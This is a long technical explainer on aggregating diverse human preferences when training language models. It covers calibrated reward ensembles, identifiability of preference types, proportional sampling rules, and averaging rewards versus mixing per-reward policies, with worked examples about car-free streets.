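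Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of people prefer response A to response B as an answer to a question about car-free streets, and 95 per cent prefer a short answer to a long one when they ask for bus times. Suppose also that each model fits its targets exactly.

1. The first reward model ranks A and the short answer higher. With a weight of 1, it leaves residuals of −0.4 and −0.05.
2. The targets for the second model are 0.1 and 0.45. Both are below one half, so it ranks B and the long answer higher. The best weights are now 0.775 and 0.225, which overstate the support for A by 0.175 and understate the support for the short answer by the same amount.
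3. The targets for the third model are 0.325 and 0.675, so it ranks B and the short answer higher. With weights of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35, the ensemble matches both splits exactly.

The second model is a poor addition until the third is added, because it favours the minority's answer on a question where hardly anyone disagrees. The procedure isn't guaranteed to repair such steps, and Halpern and colleagues present it as a heuristic. It also can't distinguish residuals that reflect people's views from those that reflect chance in who voted. With four votes per pair, an evenly divided population will often produce a 3 to 1 split, and the next reward model will train on it.

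Training the ensemble takes a modest amount of compute. Each member needs one pass over the preference data on a single Nvidia H100 processor, so the total grows in proportion to k. The paper is inconsistent about which parameters this pass changes. The main text describes everything except the new output layer as frozen, while the appendix on training describes all the parameters as being updated. The sample-size calculation above assumes a frozen network, and its result would be even worse for a fully trained one.

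### How well the ensembles matched the votes

The team trained ensembles of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, a small model released in 2024, on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes per pair | Source of the votes | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 on average | people | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | reward models | 76% |
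| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 on average | people | 84% |

Few public datasets have more than one vote on the same pair. Most comparisons in the original Reddit collection had a single labeller, and the team kept only the small part that had at least two. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response for helpfulness, and the team converted the ratings into comparisons. PersonalLLM gave the team many votes on many pairs, but the votes came from reward models built for different objectives, so they are not evidence about people.

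Halpern and colleagues compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward function, treating its ordering of each pair as an all-or-nothing vote. That function ranks the majority's choice higher on every pair, so its squared error on a pair is the square of the minority's share, or 0.16 for a 60 to 40 split. No single deterministic reward can have a lower average error. On held-out prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of just two to four members had a lower average error than this. The gains faded at around six members.

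An ensemble can beat this floor without containing any information about what people prefer. One such ensemble gives a weight of one half each to any reward function r and its negative, −r, so the ensemble's share is 0.5 on every pair. If s is the majority's share on a pair, this ensemble has an error of (s − 0.5)² and the floor is (1 − s)². The first minus the second is s − 0.75, so the ensemble beats every deterministic reward function whenever the average majority share is below 75 per cent.

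MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are both below that line. Based on the table's averages, the uninformed ensemble would beat the floor by 0.12 on MultiPref and by 0.01 on HelpSteer2, so hedging alone could explain the paper's result on MultiPref in particular. Since MultiPref's majorities are smaller than random voting would produce, predicting an even split may be close to the best possible prediction there.

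The Reddit result is better evidence. An uninformed ensemble would be 0.09 worse than the floor, so an ensemble that beats the floor must have learned something about which summaries people like and where they disagree. Reddit is also the smallest dataset, with 729 training prompts. The PersonalLLM result is similar but weaker evidence, since an uninformed ensemble would be only 0.01 worse than the floor. A single reward function whose score differences are treated as probabilities would have been a fairer comparison for all four datasets, because the floor doesn't apply to it.

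The experiments also depart from the definition of calibration, which uses responses drawn from the reference policy. The responses in these datasets came from other models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and, for the Reddit summaries, GPT-3. An ensemble that matches how people divide over those responses may not match how they would divide over the trained model's own responses.

### How much the outlier theorem excludes

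An ensemble can match the population as a whole and still contain members that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a *disagreement score*, the probability that a reward function and a randomly chosen person rank a random pair of responses differently. They prove that extreme members can't have much weight in a well-calibrated ensemble.

Choose a number c of at least 2. A member counts as an outlier if its disagreement score is higher than

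c · (lowest score that any reward function can achieve) + (c + 1)√ε.

If an ensemble's calibration error is at most ε, its outliers together have at most 1/(c − 1) of the weight. A developer can remove them using only the ensemble's own choices, without further votes. The remaining ensemble's error is then at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

The proof starts from the reward function whose choices are closest, on average, to the ensemble's shares, at a distance h. A reward function's distance from the ensemble's shares equals the rate at which it disagrees with a randomly drawn member, so members disagree with this reward function on a fraction h of pairs on average. By Markov's inequality, at most 1/(c − 1) of the weight can belong to members that disagree with it on (c − 1)h of the pairs or more. All the other members are within ch of the ensemble's shares. The ensemble's shares differ from the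 population's by at most √ε on average, which gives the second term in the threshold.

How much this rules out depends on how divided people are. Suppose a share s of people is in the majority on some pair. A reward function that ranks the majority's choice higher disagrees with a share 1 − s of people, and one that ranks the minority's choice higher disagrees with a share s. A disagreement score therefore always lies between one minus the average majority share and the average majority share. The table compares these limits with the outlier threshold for c = 3 and a calibration error of 0.01. At c = 3, the theorem allows outliers to hold up to half the weight.

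| Dataset | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Outlier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.51 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| PersonalLLM | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

In all four cases the threshold is higher than any score a reward function could have, so even one that reversed the majority on every pair would not count as an outlier. If anything, these thresholds are too low, because small panels tend to exaggerate the majority's share in the whole population and the best achievable score may be above its theoretical minimum.

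Better calibration doesn't make the bound useful for an evenly divided population. With no calibration error and c = 2, the threshold is at least 2 × (1 − average majority share). That exceeds the highest possible score whenever the average majority share is below two thirds, as it is in MultiPref. For the Reddit data, a perfect ensemble with c = 5 could have up to a quarter of its weight on reward functions that score above 0.80, and these agree with the minority almost everywhere.

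The theorem gives a stronger guarantee where people mostly agree, though there is little need for an ensemble in that case. If the average majority share were 97 per cent and the calibration error 0.0001, then with c = 11 at most a tenth of the weight could belong to members with scores above 0.45, and removing them would leave an error of at most about 0.012.

The score also counts how often a reward function disagrees with people but ignores how serious each disagreement is. If a member matches the majority on nearly every prompt but prefers dangerous advice on 1 per cent of them, those preferences add at most 0.01 to its score. A developer who wants to exclude such members would do better to check directly for harmful preferences than to prune by disagreement score. Halpern and colleagues themselves doubt that calibration is always appropriate for highly contested or sensitive questions,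 and suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for these.

### Best-of-N in place of trained policies

The method is meant to produce a set of policies that behave differently, but the team didn't fine-tune any. Instead, it used best-of-N sampling to estimate how the policies would differ. The fine-tuned starting model generated 100 varied continuations for each of 50 prompts that the ensemble had not seen in training, and every reward model in the ensemble ranked them. The prompts for three of the ensembles came from PRISM, a collection that covers values and controversial topics, and those for the Reddit ensemble came from the Reddit dataset's validation set.

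The team then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs of continuations two rankings put in the same order. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The reward models in each ensemble ranked the continuations differently, but the correlations were highest in the Reddit ensemble. The Reddit dataset therefore had both the best evidence of calibration and the least varied reward models, as one might expect where annotators mostly agree.

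Low correlations show that the reward models differ, but not that they differ in the way people do. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical judgements often ranked different responses highest only because their random seeds differed. A useful control would have been to train several reward models on the same soft labels with different seeds. If the rankings from these models had correlated much more strongly than those from the ensemble's members, the ensemble's extra variety would have come from the residual training.

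The team's hand-picked examples in the paper's appendix suggest fairly mild differences between the selected responses. All five reward models shown selected a cautious answer to whether the Bible is based on facts. One answer stressed spiritual guidance, while another treated some parts of the Bible as historically confirmed and others as symbolic. The first and fifth reward models selected the same response to a question about which sport is the hardest. The first selected a response disputing the premise of a question about how long capitalism has until it fails, and the third selected one listing ways capitalism might decline. Halpern and colleagues describe the outputs as varying meaningfully without reaching contradictory extremes. All the candidate responses came from one starting model, which limits how much the selected responses could differ.

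As of October 2026, no published follow-up appears to train policies on a pairwise calibrated ensemble. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) comes closest. It builds small portfolios of policies, including fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. But its policies correspond to different weightings of named objectives, such as brevity and helpfulness, rather than to reward functions fitted to divided votes. It shows that training a small set of policies is practical, at least for small models, but leaves open whether calibrated rewards would give calibrated behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, which the four researchers wrote with two others, warns that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them.

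## What calibrated rewards settle about behaviour, and what they leave open

Even if an ensemble matches how people divide on every pair of responses, a mixture of its policies may not produce each response as often as people would choose it. That conclusion also requires that each policy produces the response its own reward function ranks highest, and that people's pairwise comparisons determine how many of them rank each response highest. The first assumption is roughly true when the KL penalty is weak and the reference policy doesn't strongly favour one response. The second is false when there are three or more responses, however many comparisons the developer collects.

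### From a reward's ranking to a policy's output

Halpern and colleagues examine the first assumption in an appendix to their paper on pairwise calibration. Take one member rⱼ of the ensemble, and consider only the occasions on which its optimal policy produces either y₁ or y₂. The fraction of these on which it produces y₁ is

qⱼ = σ( [ rⱼ(y₁) − rⱼ(y₂) ] / β + log[ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] ).

The definition of pairwise calibration replaces qⱼ with 1 if rⱼ scores y₁ higher, and with 0 otherwise. *Policy-level calibration* would keep qⱼ and compare the weighted average Σⱼ αⱼ qⱼ with the share of people who prefer y₁. Halpern and colleagues use the simpler definition because policy-level calibration depends on the reference policy, which complicates the proofs and the training. They defend it as an approximation when the penalty is weak, because qⱼ is then close to 1 or 0.

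The accuracy of this approximation depends on the reference policy and on the size of the reward gap relative to β. Suppose a reward function scores one response 0.4 higher than its rival and β is 0.1. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the trained policy picks the higher-scoring one 98 per cent of the time. If the reference policy makes that response 50 times less likely than its rival, the figure drops to 52 per cent, because log 50 is about 3.9 and almost cancels the reward term of 0.4/0.1 = 4. With equal reference probabilities and a gap of only 0.05, the figure is 62 per cent. Pairwise calibration counts each of these cases as a full vote for the higher-scoring response.

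Lowering β to 0.05 helps, raising the 52 per cent to 98 per cent. But the weaker penalty also moves the trained policy further from the reference policy, and calibration error is averaged over pairs of responses that the reference policy produces. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 100 times, and a reward function scores that response 1 point higher than all the others, which have equal scores. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives that response 99.6 per cent of the time, yet it appears in only about 2 per cent of the pairs used to measure calibration. Even if an ensemble misjudged all those pairs completely, they would add at most 0.02 to its calibration error.

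Errors about the highest-ranked responses are common. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, for example, often ranked different summaries first. Good calibration on typical pairs is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the few responses that a strongly trained policy will produce. To measure calibration on those responses, a developer would have to collect new votes on them.

Even policy-level calibration would not make a mixture's output match people's comparisons. An example is the earlier ensemble for car-free streets in which both reward functions score exemptions (B) at 0.7, between broad expansion (A) and no change (C). At β = 0.1, the weighted average of qⱼ for B against C is 0.62, close to the 60 per cent of people who prefer exemptions to no change. But the mixture produces B about 5 per cent of the time and C about 38 per cent, so B makes up only 11 per cent of the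 outputs that are either B or C.

This happens because the 60 per cent who prefer B to C like A even more, so the policy that represents them mostly produces A. That is reasonable if each response should appear in proportion to the number of people who like it best. A mixture reproduces its members' first choices, and their opinions about lower-ranked responses hardly affect it.

### Comparisons leave first choices open

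When β is very small, a policy mixture produces each response with a probability equal to the total weight of the reward functions that rank it highest. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call the corresponding voting rule *random dictatorship*. The rule draws one person at random and selects that person's favourite option, so each option's probability is the share of people who rank it first. A policy mixture applies this rule to the members of the ensemble, so it gives the right result for the population only if the members' first choices match the population's.

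Calibration doesn't guarantee that they match. Take again the city where half the residents rank the three positions on car-free streets A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so every comparison splits 50 to 50. The splits would be the same if a sixth of the residents held each of the six possible orders, but the shares who rank A, B and C first would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) instead of (1/2, 0, 1/2).

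An ensemble with one reward function for each order in a population has two members for the polarised population and six for the evenly spread one. Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated to both populations, but the two-member mixture never recommends exemptions, while the six-member mixture recommends them a third of the time.

Halpern and colleagues write that, ideally, the share of reward functions that rank a response highest within a set would match the share of people who rank it highest, but that no method can recover those shares from pairwise data alone. They cite earlier work showing that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same comparisons.

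The ambiguity can remain even when every pair has a clear majority instead of an exact tie. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two populations. In the first, a third of people hold each of the orders A B C, B A C and C A B. In the second, two thirds hold A B C and one third hold C B A. In both populations, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. However, the shares ranking A, B and C first are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the first population and (2/3, 0, 1/3) in the second.

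A method that learns only from comparisons receives the same input from both populations, so it must return the same policy for both and therefore cannot implement random dictatorship. This applies to any ensemble fitted to pairwise vote shares, regardless of its size or how well it fits.

### Different rankings can give the same behaviour

Reward functions can also rank many pairs of responses differently and still produce nearly the same behaviour. Suppose one scores responses A, B and C as 1, 0.3 and 0, and another scores them as 1, 0 and 0.3. They rank B and C in opposite orders, but at β = 0.1 the policy for each produces A 99.9 per cent of the time.

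The evidence that calibrated ensembles behave diversely rests on the rank correlations that Halpern and colleagues measured between reward models. That evidence is weakened because two reward models can have a low rank correlation and still favour the same continuation. Kendall's correlation gives equal weight to all 4,950 pairs among the 100 continuations of a prompt, and only 99 of those pairs include the top one. If two reward models agreed on the best continuation and ordered the other 99 independently, their expected correlation would be 0.02, close to the zero expected for unrelated rankings. Best-of-100 sampling would still return the same text for both.

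A high correlation can also mislead. If two rankings of 100 continuations differ only in the order of the top two, their correlation is 0.9996, but best-of-100 sampling returns a different text for each. It would be more informative to report how often two reward models select the same continuation and, when they select different ones, how much the texts differ in substance.

### Dividing probability without knowing first choices

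Comparisons do limit what the first choices can be. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to B and also prefers A to C, so the share who rank A first can't be larger than A's share in either comparison. For each option yᵢ, Kim and colleagues take the smallest of these shares as an upper bound:

uᵢ = the minimum, over all other options y, of the share of people who prefer yᵢ to y.

They then give each option a probability in proportion to its bound. With M options, the rule is

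π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_M).

The table applies the rule to the four populations described above. The last column gives the lowest ratio of an option's probability to the share of people who rank it first, excluding options nobody ranks first. Under random dictatorship, this ratio would be 1.

| Population | First choices (A, B, C) | Upper bounds | Policy under the rule | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
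| Half A B C, half C B A | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 |
| All six orders equally | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| Two thirds A B C, one third C B A | (2/3, 0, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 3/4 |
| A third each A B C, B A C, C A B | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 3/4 |

In the polarised population, the rule recommends exemptions a third of the time, although nobody ranks them first. Some people might welcome this, since exemptions are everyone's second choice. But the rule would recommend them just as often if people had no pattern of preferences and every comparison were therefore tied.

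Because no group is larger than its bound, every group's favourite gets at least 1/(u₁ + … + u_M) of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of this share for every population. If all comparisons are tied, any method must give some option a probability of at most 1/M, but the same ties can arise when half the population ranks that option first and half ranks it last.

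The proportional rule achieves this limit. For any two options, uᵢ + uⱼ is at most 1, because each bound is at most its own option's side of the comparison between them, and the two sides sum to 1. Summing over all pairs shows that the bounds total at most M/2, so the guaranteed ratio is at least 2/M. That is two thirds for three options but only one tenth for 20.

The number of options is hard to define for a language model, which can express one position in many ways. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern and colleagues warn that sets of generated responses often contain many near-duplicates, and that adding more can change the scores of a fitted Bradley–Terry reward. The proportional rule has a similar weakness. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to C, the rule produces C 40 per cent of the time. If four paraphrases of A are then added, and people choose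 between the five versions at random, each version has a bound of 0.5 while C keeps its bound of 0.4, so the probability of C falls to 14 per cent. Random dictatorship would leave it at 40 per cent. A developer who used the proportional rule would first have to group responses that make the same point.

The proportional rule limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 per cent of people rank three options A B C, 45 per cent rank them B A C, and 25 per cent rank them C A B. The Borda count, which scores an option by how often people prefer it to the others, selects A. If the 45 per cent pretend to rank A last, the probability of selecting B rises from 0 to 100 per cent under the Borda count, but only from 36 to 45 per cent, the group's actual share, under the proportional rule.

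Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. If 60 per cent of people share a favourite, a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner gives that option a probability of 1, even if the other 40 per cent all favour something else. No rule can always select the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some positive fraction of its share. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by multiplying each bound uᵢ by exp(κuᵢ) before dividing by the total. At κ = 0 the rule is proportional. As κ grows, the probability concentrates on the option with the largest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

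### How the proportional rule performed

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they sampled 100,000 comparisons from these rankings. They also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks with simulated evaluators. One task had 10 questions about favourite colours, with 10 colours as answers and 1,000 evaluators. The other two used 52,000 general instructions and split the population into groups of 80 and 20 per cent, by level of expertise in one task and by friendliness of style in the other.

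The table compares the proportional rule (κ = 0) with standard methods. The win rate is the chance that a random evaluator prefers the policy's output to the alternative, either a film picked at random or a response from the original language model.

| Task | Proportional rule: win rate | Proportional rule: lowest ratio | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
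| Films | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.78 (RLHF) | 0 |
| Colours | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.86 (DPO) | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.77 (DPO) | 0.13 |
| Style | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 (DPO) | 0.38 |

The film results follow the theory closely. RLHF without a KL penalty put all its probability on too few films, so some groups got nothing. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, did the same and had a win rate of 0.77. The upper bounds averaged 0.19, which guarantees a ratio of at least 0.26, and the rule achieved a ratio of 0.49. As κ increased, the rule's win rate rose to match RLHF's and its ratio fell to zero. A group that misreported gained 0.061 in probability on average under RLHF, and less than 0.001 under the rule at κ = 1.

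The language-model results are much weaker. With 10 colours, applying the rule exactly would guarantee a ratio of at least 0.2, but the fine-tuned model reached only 0.09, so estimating the bounds or training the policy lost more than half of the guaranteed ratio. With two kinds of response, the rule should in theory match the groups' shares exactly, giving a ratio of 1, but it reached only 0.50 on style and 0.14 on expertise, where DPO did almost as well.

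Kim and colleagues blame part of this on GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they used to classify the responses by group, and call the results initial evidence. The experiments support the rule as a way of turning known comparisons into probabilities, but they don't yet show that fine-tuning can make a language model follow those probabilities.

### What choices among three responses reveal

A developer can also collect choices among three or more responses instead of comparisons between two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such choices can reveal the hidden types of people in a population, whereas comparisons between two responses can't.

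Their analysis assumes that each person has a linear reward r(x, y) = v · ψ(x, y). The vector ψ describes the response's features, such as its relevance and style, and v contains the weight that the person gives to each feature. These weights vary across the population according to an unknown distribution f. People choose with some randomness, and the share who pick y₁ from n responses is

P(y₁) = ∫ [ exp(v · ψ(x, y₁)) / Σᵢ exp(v · ψ(x, yᵢ)) ] f(v) dv.

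With n = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model averaged over people. The distribution f is *identifiable* if no other distribution gives the same shares for all possible features. If f isn't identifiable, even unlimited data of the same kind isn't enough to determine it.

Comparisons can fail to distinguish a population split into two strongly opposed camps from one in which everyone is indifferent. Suppose half the population has weights v and the other half has −v. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, every comparison splits 50 to 50 whatever v is, including v = 0, where nobody has a preference.

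A third response separates these two populations. Suppose the only feature is how much a response favours change, with values of 1 for broad expansion (A), 0 for exemptions (B) and −1 for no change (C). If half the people give this feature a weight of 3 and half a weight of −3, then about 48 per cent choose A, 48 per cent choose C and 5 per cent choose B. If everyone gives it a weight of 0, each response gets a third of the choices.

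The general theorem comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate for language models. It needs only one choice per person, and people don't have to rank the responses they reject, but it assumes an unlimited number of people. Besides the linear reward and this form of randomness, it has four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses.
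- A person's weights are independent of the features of the responses that person sees.
- The features can take every value in some region around zero.
- The distribution f doesn't have very heavy tails, so that its moments (the averages of the weights, their squares, their cubes and so on) determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this.

The condition about zero helps explain why the third response matters. When the responses barely differ, the curvature of the choice probabilities depends on the average squares and products of people's weights, which measure how spread out the weights are. With only two responses, each starts at a probability of one half, where the curve σ has no curvature, so the spread has no effect on the data. Adding a third response lowers the starting probability to one third, where the corresponding curve bends, so the spread does affect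 the data.

A developer can't learn from comparisons how many people have weights v and how many have −v, because the two types cancel, but can learn the difference between these numbers. If everyone gives positive weight to the same feature, such as accuracy, then nobody's weights are the exact opposite of anyone else's, and comparisons identify f under the theorem's other conditions. Chidambaram and colleagues call binary comparisons "fundamentally insufficient" however large the dataset, but this is too strong if a developer can justify an assumption like this one.

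Statisticians have terms for this distinction. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines a mixture as strictly identifiable if the data determine its parameters whatever their values, except for how the types are labelled. It is generically identifiable if any exceptions make up a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen set of values will almost surely avoid them. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines generic identifiability for a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types. Two exactly opposite types are an exception in this sense, because almost any small change to one of them breaks the symmetry.

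Three responses may also be too few. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, consider types that follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Adapting an earlier result, they show that a mixture of k types isn't identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 responses or fewer. Two types therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three types need at least six.

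In their example, half the population ranks four responses A > B > C > D and half ranks them B > A > D > C. A population split evenly between A > B > D > C and B > A > C > D would produce the same rankings of any three responses. Data from such rankings therefore can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

This is consistent with the theorem about three responses, because Li and colleagues let each type score every response freely, so a type's score for one response can't be used to infer its score for another. In the linear model, the same few weights determine a person's opinion of every response, so choices on one prompt are evidence about preferences on all the others. Three responses are enough only if the linear model describes people well.

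The theorem's conditions may be hard to meet. Text doesn't vary continuously, so a dataset can only approximate the required range of features. The independence condition holds if the developer assigns prompts at random, but it is likely to fail if people write their own, because those who ask about car-free streets probably have different views on them from those who don't. The theorem also doesn't establish how many people a developer would need in practice.

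The experimental evidence is also modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make a single choice among short descriptions of behaviour. They trained a set of policies with a method that infers the hidden types, and measured how accurately the best policy for each type predicted its preferences. When users chose among three descriptions instead of two, accuracy for the opposite types rose from 52 and 55 per cent to 58 per cent for both, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65 to 63 per cent. Some of the improvement may simply reflect the extra information in a choice among three. Policies trained with the true types known, and with plenty of data, reached 76, 77 and 71 per cent.

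In a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, a small language model trained on pairwise comparisons did no better than chance at identifying which of three or four types had produced each one, but it recovered the types when trained on longer rankings. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because a single comparison contains little information about who made it, even if the types are known.

Another option is to collect many comparisons from each person and record who made them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can be worked out from the odds of that person's choices, provided the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as there are features. A reward based on 4,096 features would need at least 4,096 comparisons per person, and each would need repeating because one vote isn't enough to estimate the odds. The approach is practical only if a short list of features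 describes people's preferences well.

Rankings are easier to obtain. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at a time, and Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that developers often convert such rankings into pairs. Keeping the rankings whole would preserve each contractor's first choice. With enough contractors per prompt, a developer could then check whether the share of reward functions that rank a response highest matches the share of people who do, without assuming that rewards are linear. The check would cover only the ranked responses, because people's first choices among four responses don't determine their first choices among five.

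## Averaging the rewards or mixing the policies

A developer with a reward ensemble can train one policy on the average of the rewards, or train a policy on each reward and draw one at random for each request. Averaging favours responses that every member of the ensemble scores fairly well, while mixing produces the response each member scores highest, in proportion to that member's weight. Averaging is the right choice if the members are competing guesses about a single correct reward. If they represent people who disagree, averaging makes sense only when a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on another's, and the developer can't establish that from ordinary preference data.

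### Geometric and arithmetic means

Write r̄(y) = Σⱼ αⱼ rⱼ(y) for the weighted mean of the rewards. The optimal policy for r̄ is proportional to π₀(y) · exp( r̄(y)/β ). Because the weights sum to one, we can split π₀(y) into factors π₀(y)^αⱼ, one for each member, which gives

π₀(y) · exp( r̄(y)/β ) = Πⱼ [ π₀(y) · exp( rⱼ(y)/β ) ]^αⱼ = Πⱼ [ Zⱼ · πⱼ(y) ]^αⱼ.

The constants Zⱼ are the same for every response, so they drop out when we scale the probabilities to sum to one:

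π_avg(y) = Πⱼ πⱼ(y)^αⱼ / S, where S is the sum of Πⱼ πⱼ(y)^αⱼ over all responses.

The averaged-reward policy is therefore the normalised weighted geometric mean of the per-reward policies, whereas the policy mixture, Σⱼ αⱼ πⱼ(y), is their weighted arithmetic mean. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives a version of the geometric-mean result for weights that don't sum to one.

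The identity also offers a way to approximate the averaged-reward policy without training it. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) runs the per-reward policies side by side and, at each step, picks the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. The result is approximate because two policies may assign similar probabilities to the opening of a response but very different ones to the rest. On Reddit summaries, the method generally gave better trade-offs between two rewards than reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards, but on a dialogue task it was worse at balancing harmlessness and humour.

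*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) describes the two means as solutions to different minimisation problems. The arithmetic mean is the policy q with the lowest average KL(πⱼ ‖ q), which is large if q rarely produces something that a member often produces. The geometric mean has the lowest average KL(q ‖ πⱼ), which is large if q often produces something that a member hardly ever produces.

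The two means therefore differ most when one policy gives a response almost no probability. In the car-free streets example, r₁ (weight 0.6) scores expansion (A), exemptions (B) and no change (C) as 1, b and 0, and r₂ (weight 0.4) scores them as 0, b and 1. With b = 0.7 and β = 0.1, π₁ gives A a probability of 0.953 and π₂ gives it about 0.00004. The arithmetic mean for A is still 0.57, but the geometric mean, before normalising, is 0.953^0.6 × 0.00004^0.4, or about 0.017. The geometric mean is 0.047 for B and 0.002 for C, which makes B clearly the most likely response even though each policy produces it less than 5 per cent of the time.

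The geometric mean gives a response zero probability if any member does. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect". Policies trained with a KL penalty give some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, so a member can only make such a response less likely. If a member of weight αⱼ lowers its score for one response by D, the response's odds under the averaged policy are multiplied by exp(−αⱼD/β). For a member with a weight of 0.05 at β = 0.1, lowering the score by 1 point cuts the odds by 39 per cent, and lowering it by 10 points divides them by about 150.

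In a mixture, that member can raise or lower a response's probability by at most 5 percentage points, however extreme its score. If it favours dangerous advice, the mixture will therefore give that advice in up to 5 per cent of requests. Averaging the rewards lets the other members suppress the advice, unless that member's scores are extreme.

### Who gains from averaging

The table shows both policies for the car-free streets example, with the average reward that each group gets by its own scoring.

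| b | β | Policy | A | B | C | Majority's reward | Minority's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Mixture | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Averaged | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Mixture | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Averaged | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Mixture | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
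| 0.3 | 0.05 | Averaged | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With b = 0.7, both groups do better under averaging. Each would rather have the compromise for certain than a lottery between its favourite and least favourite responses, but the mixture almost never produces the compromise because neither group ranks it first.

When b = 0.3, the compromise is poor and averaging mostly produces the majority's favourite. The minority's average reward is 0.13, compared with 0.40 under the mixture. Halving β cuts the probability of the minority's favourite under averaging from 11 per cent to 2 per cent, but the mixture stays at 60 to 40.

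As β approaches zero, the averaged policy always produces B if b > 0.6, which gives both groups a reward of b instead of the 0.6 and 0.4 they get from the mixture. If b < 0.6, it always produces A, and the minority gets a reward of 0. With a strong penalty, the two policies are nearly the same. At β = 1 and b = 0.7, the mixture gives the three responses probabilities of (0.35, 0.35, 0.29), and the averaged policy gives them (0.34, 0.38, 0.28).

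By the shortfall identity, the mixture falls short of the averaged policy on the averaged objective by β times its KL divergence from that policy. The shortfall is 0.123 for b = 0.7 and 0.029 for b = 0.3. It is smaller at b = 0.3 because the majority's gain from averaging and the minority's loss nearly cancel in the objective. A developer who looked only at this figure would conclude that the choice matters less at b = 0.3, even though the minority has the most to lose there.

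### The argument for averaging

The argument has three premises:

1. Each reward function measures how good a response is for the people it represents, and a point is worth the same whoever those people are.
2. The aim is to maximise the weighted sum of what people get.
3. One policy has to serve everyone, for example because the developer can't tell users apart.

The KL penalty doesn't depend on which reward we use, so the weighted sum of the members' objectives is the objective for r̄, which the averaged-reward policy maximises. Therefore, no other policy can give every group a higher reward after the penalty. The mixture has no such guarantee, as the case of b = 0.7 shows.

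For the second premise, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) appeals to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that adding a constant to all of one group's scores shouldn't change how we rank responses for the whole population, because it changes none of that group's choices. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores (plus a constant) meets this requirement.

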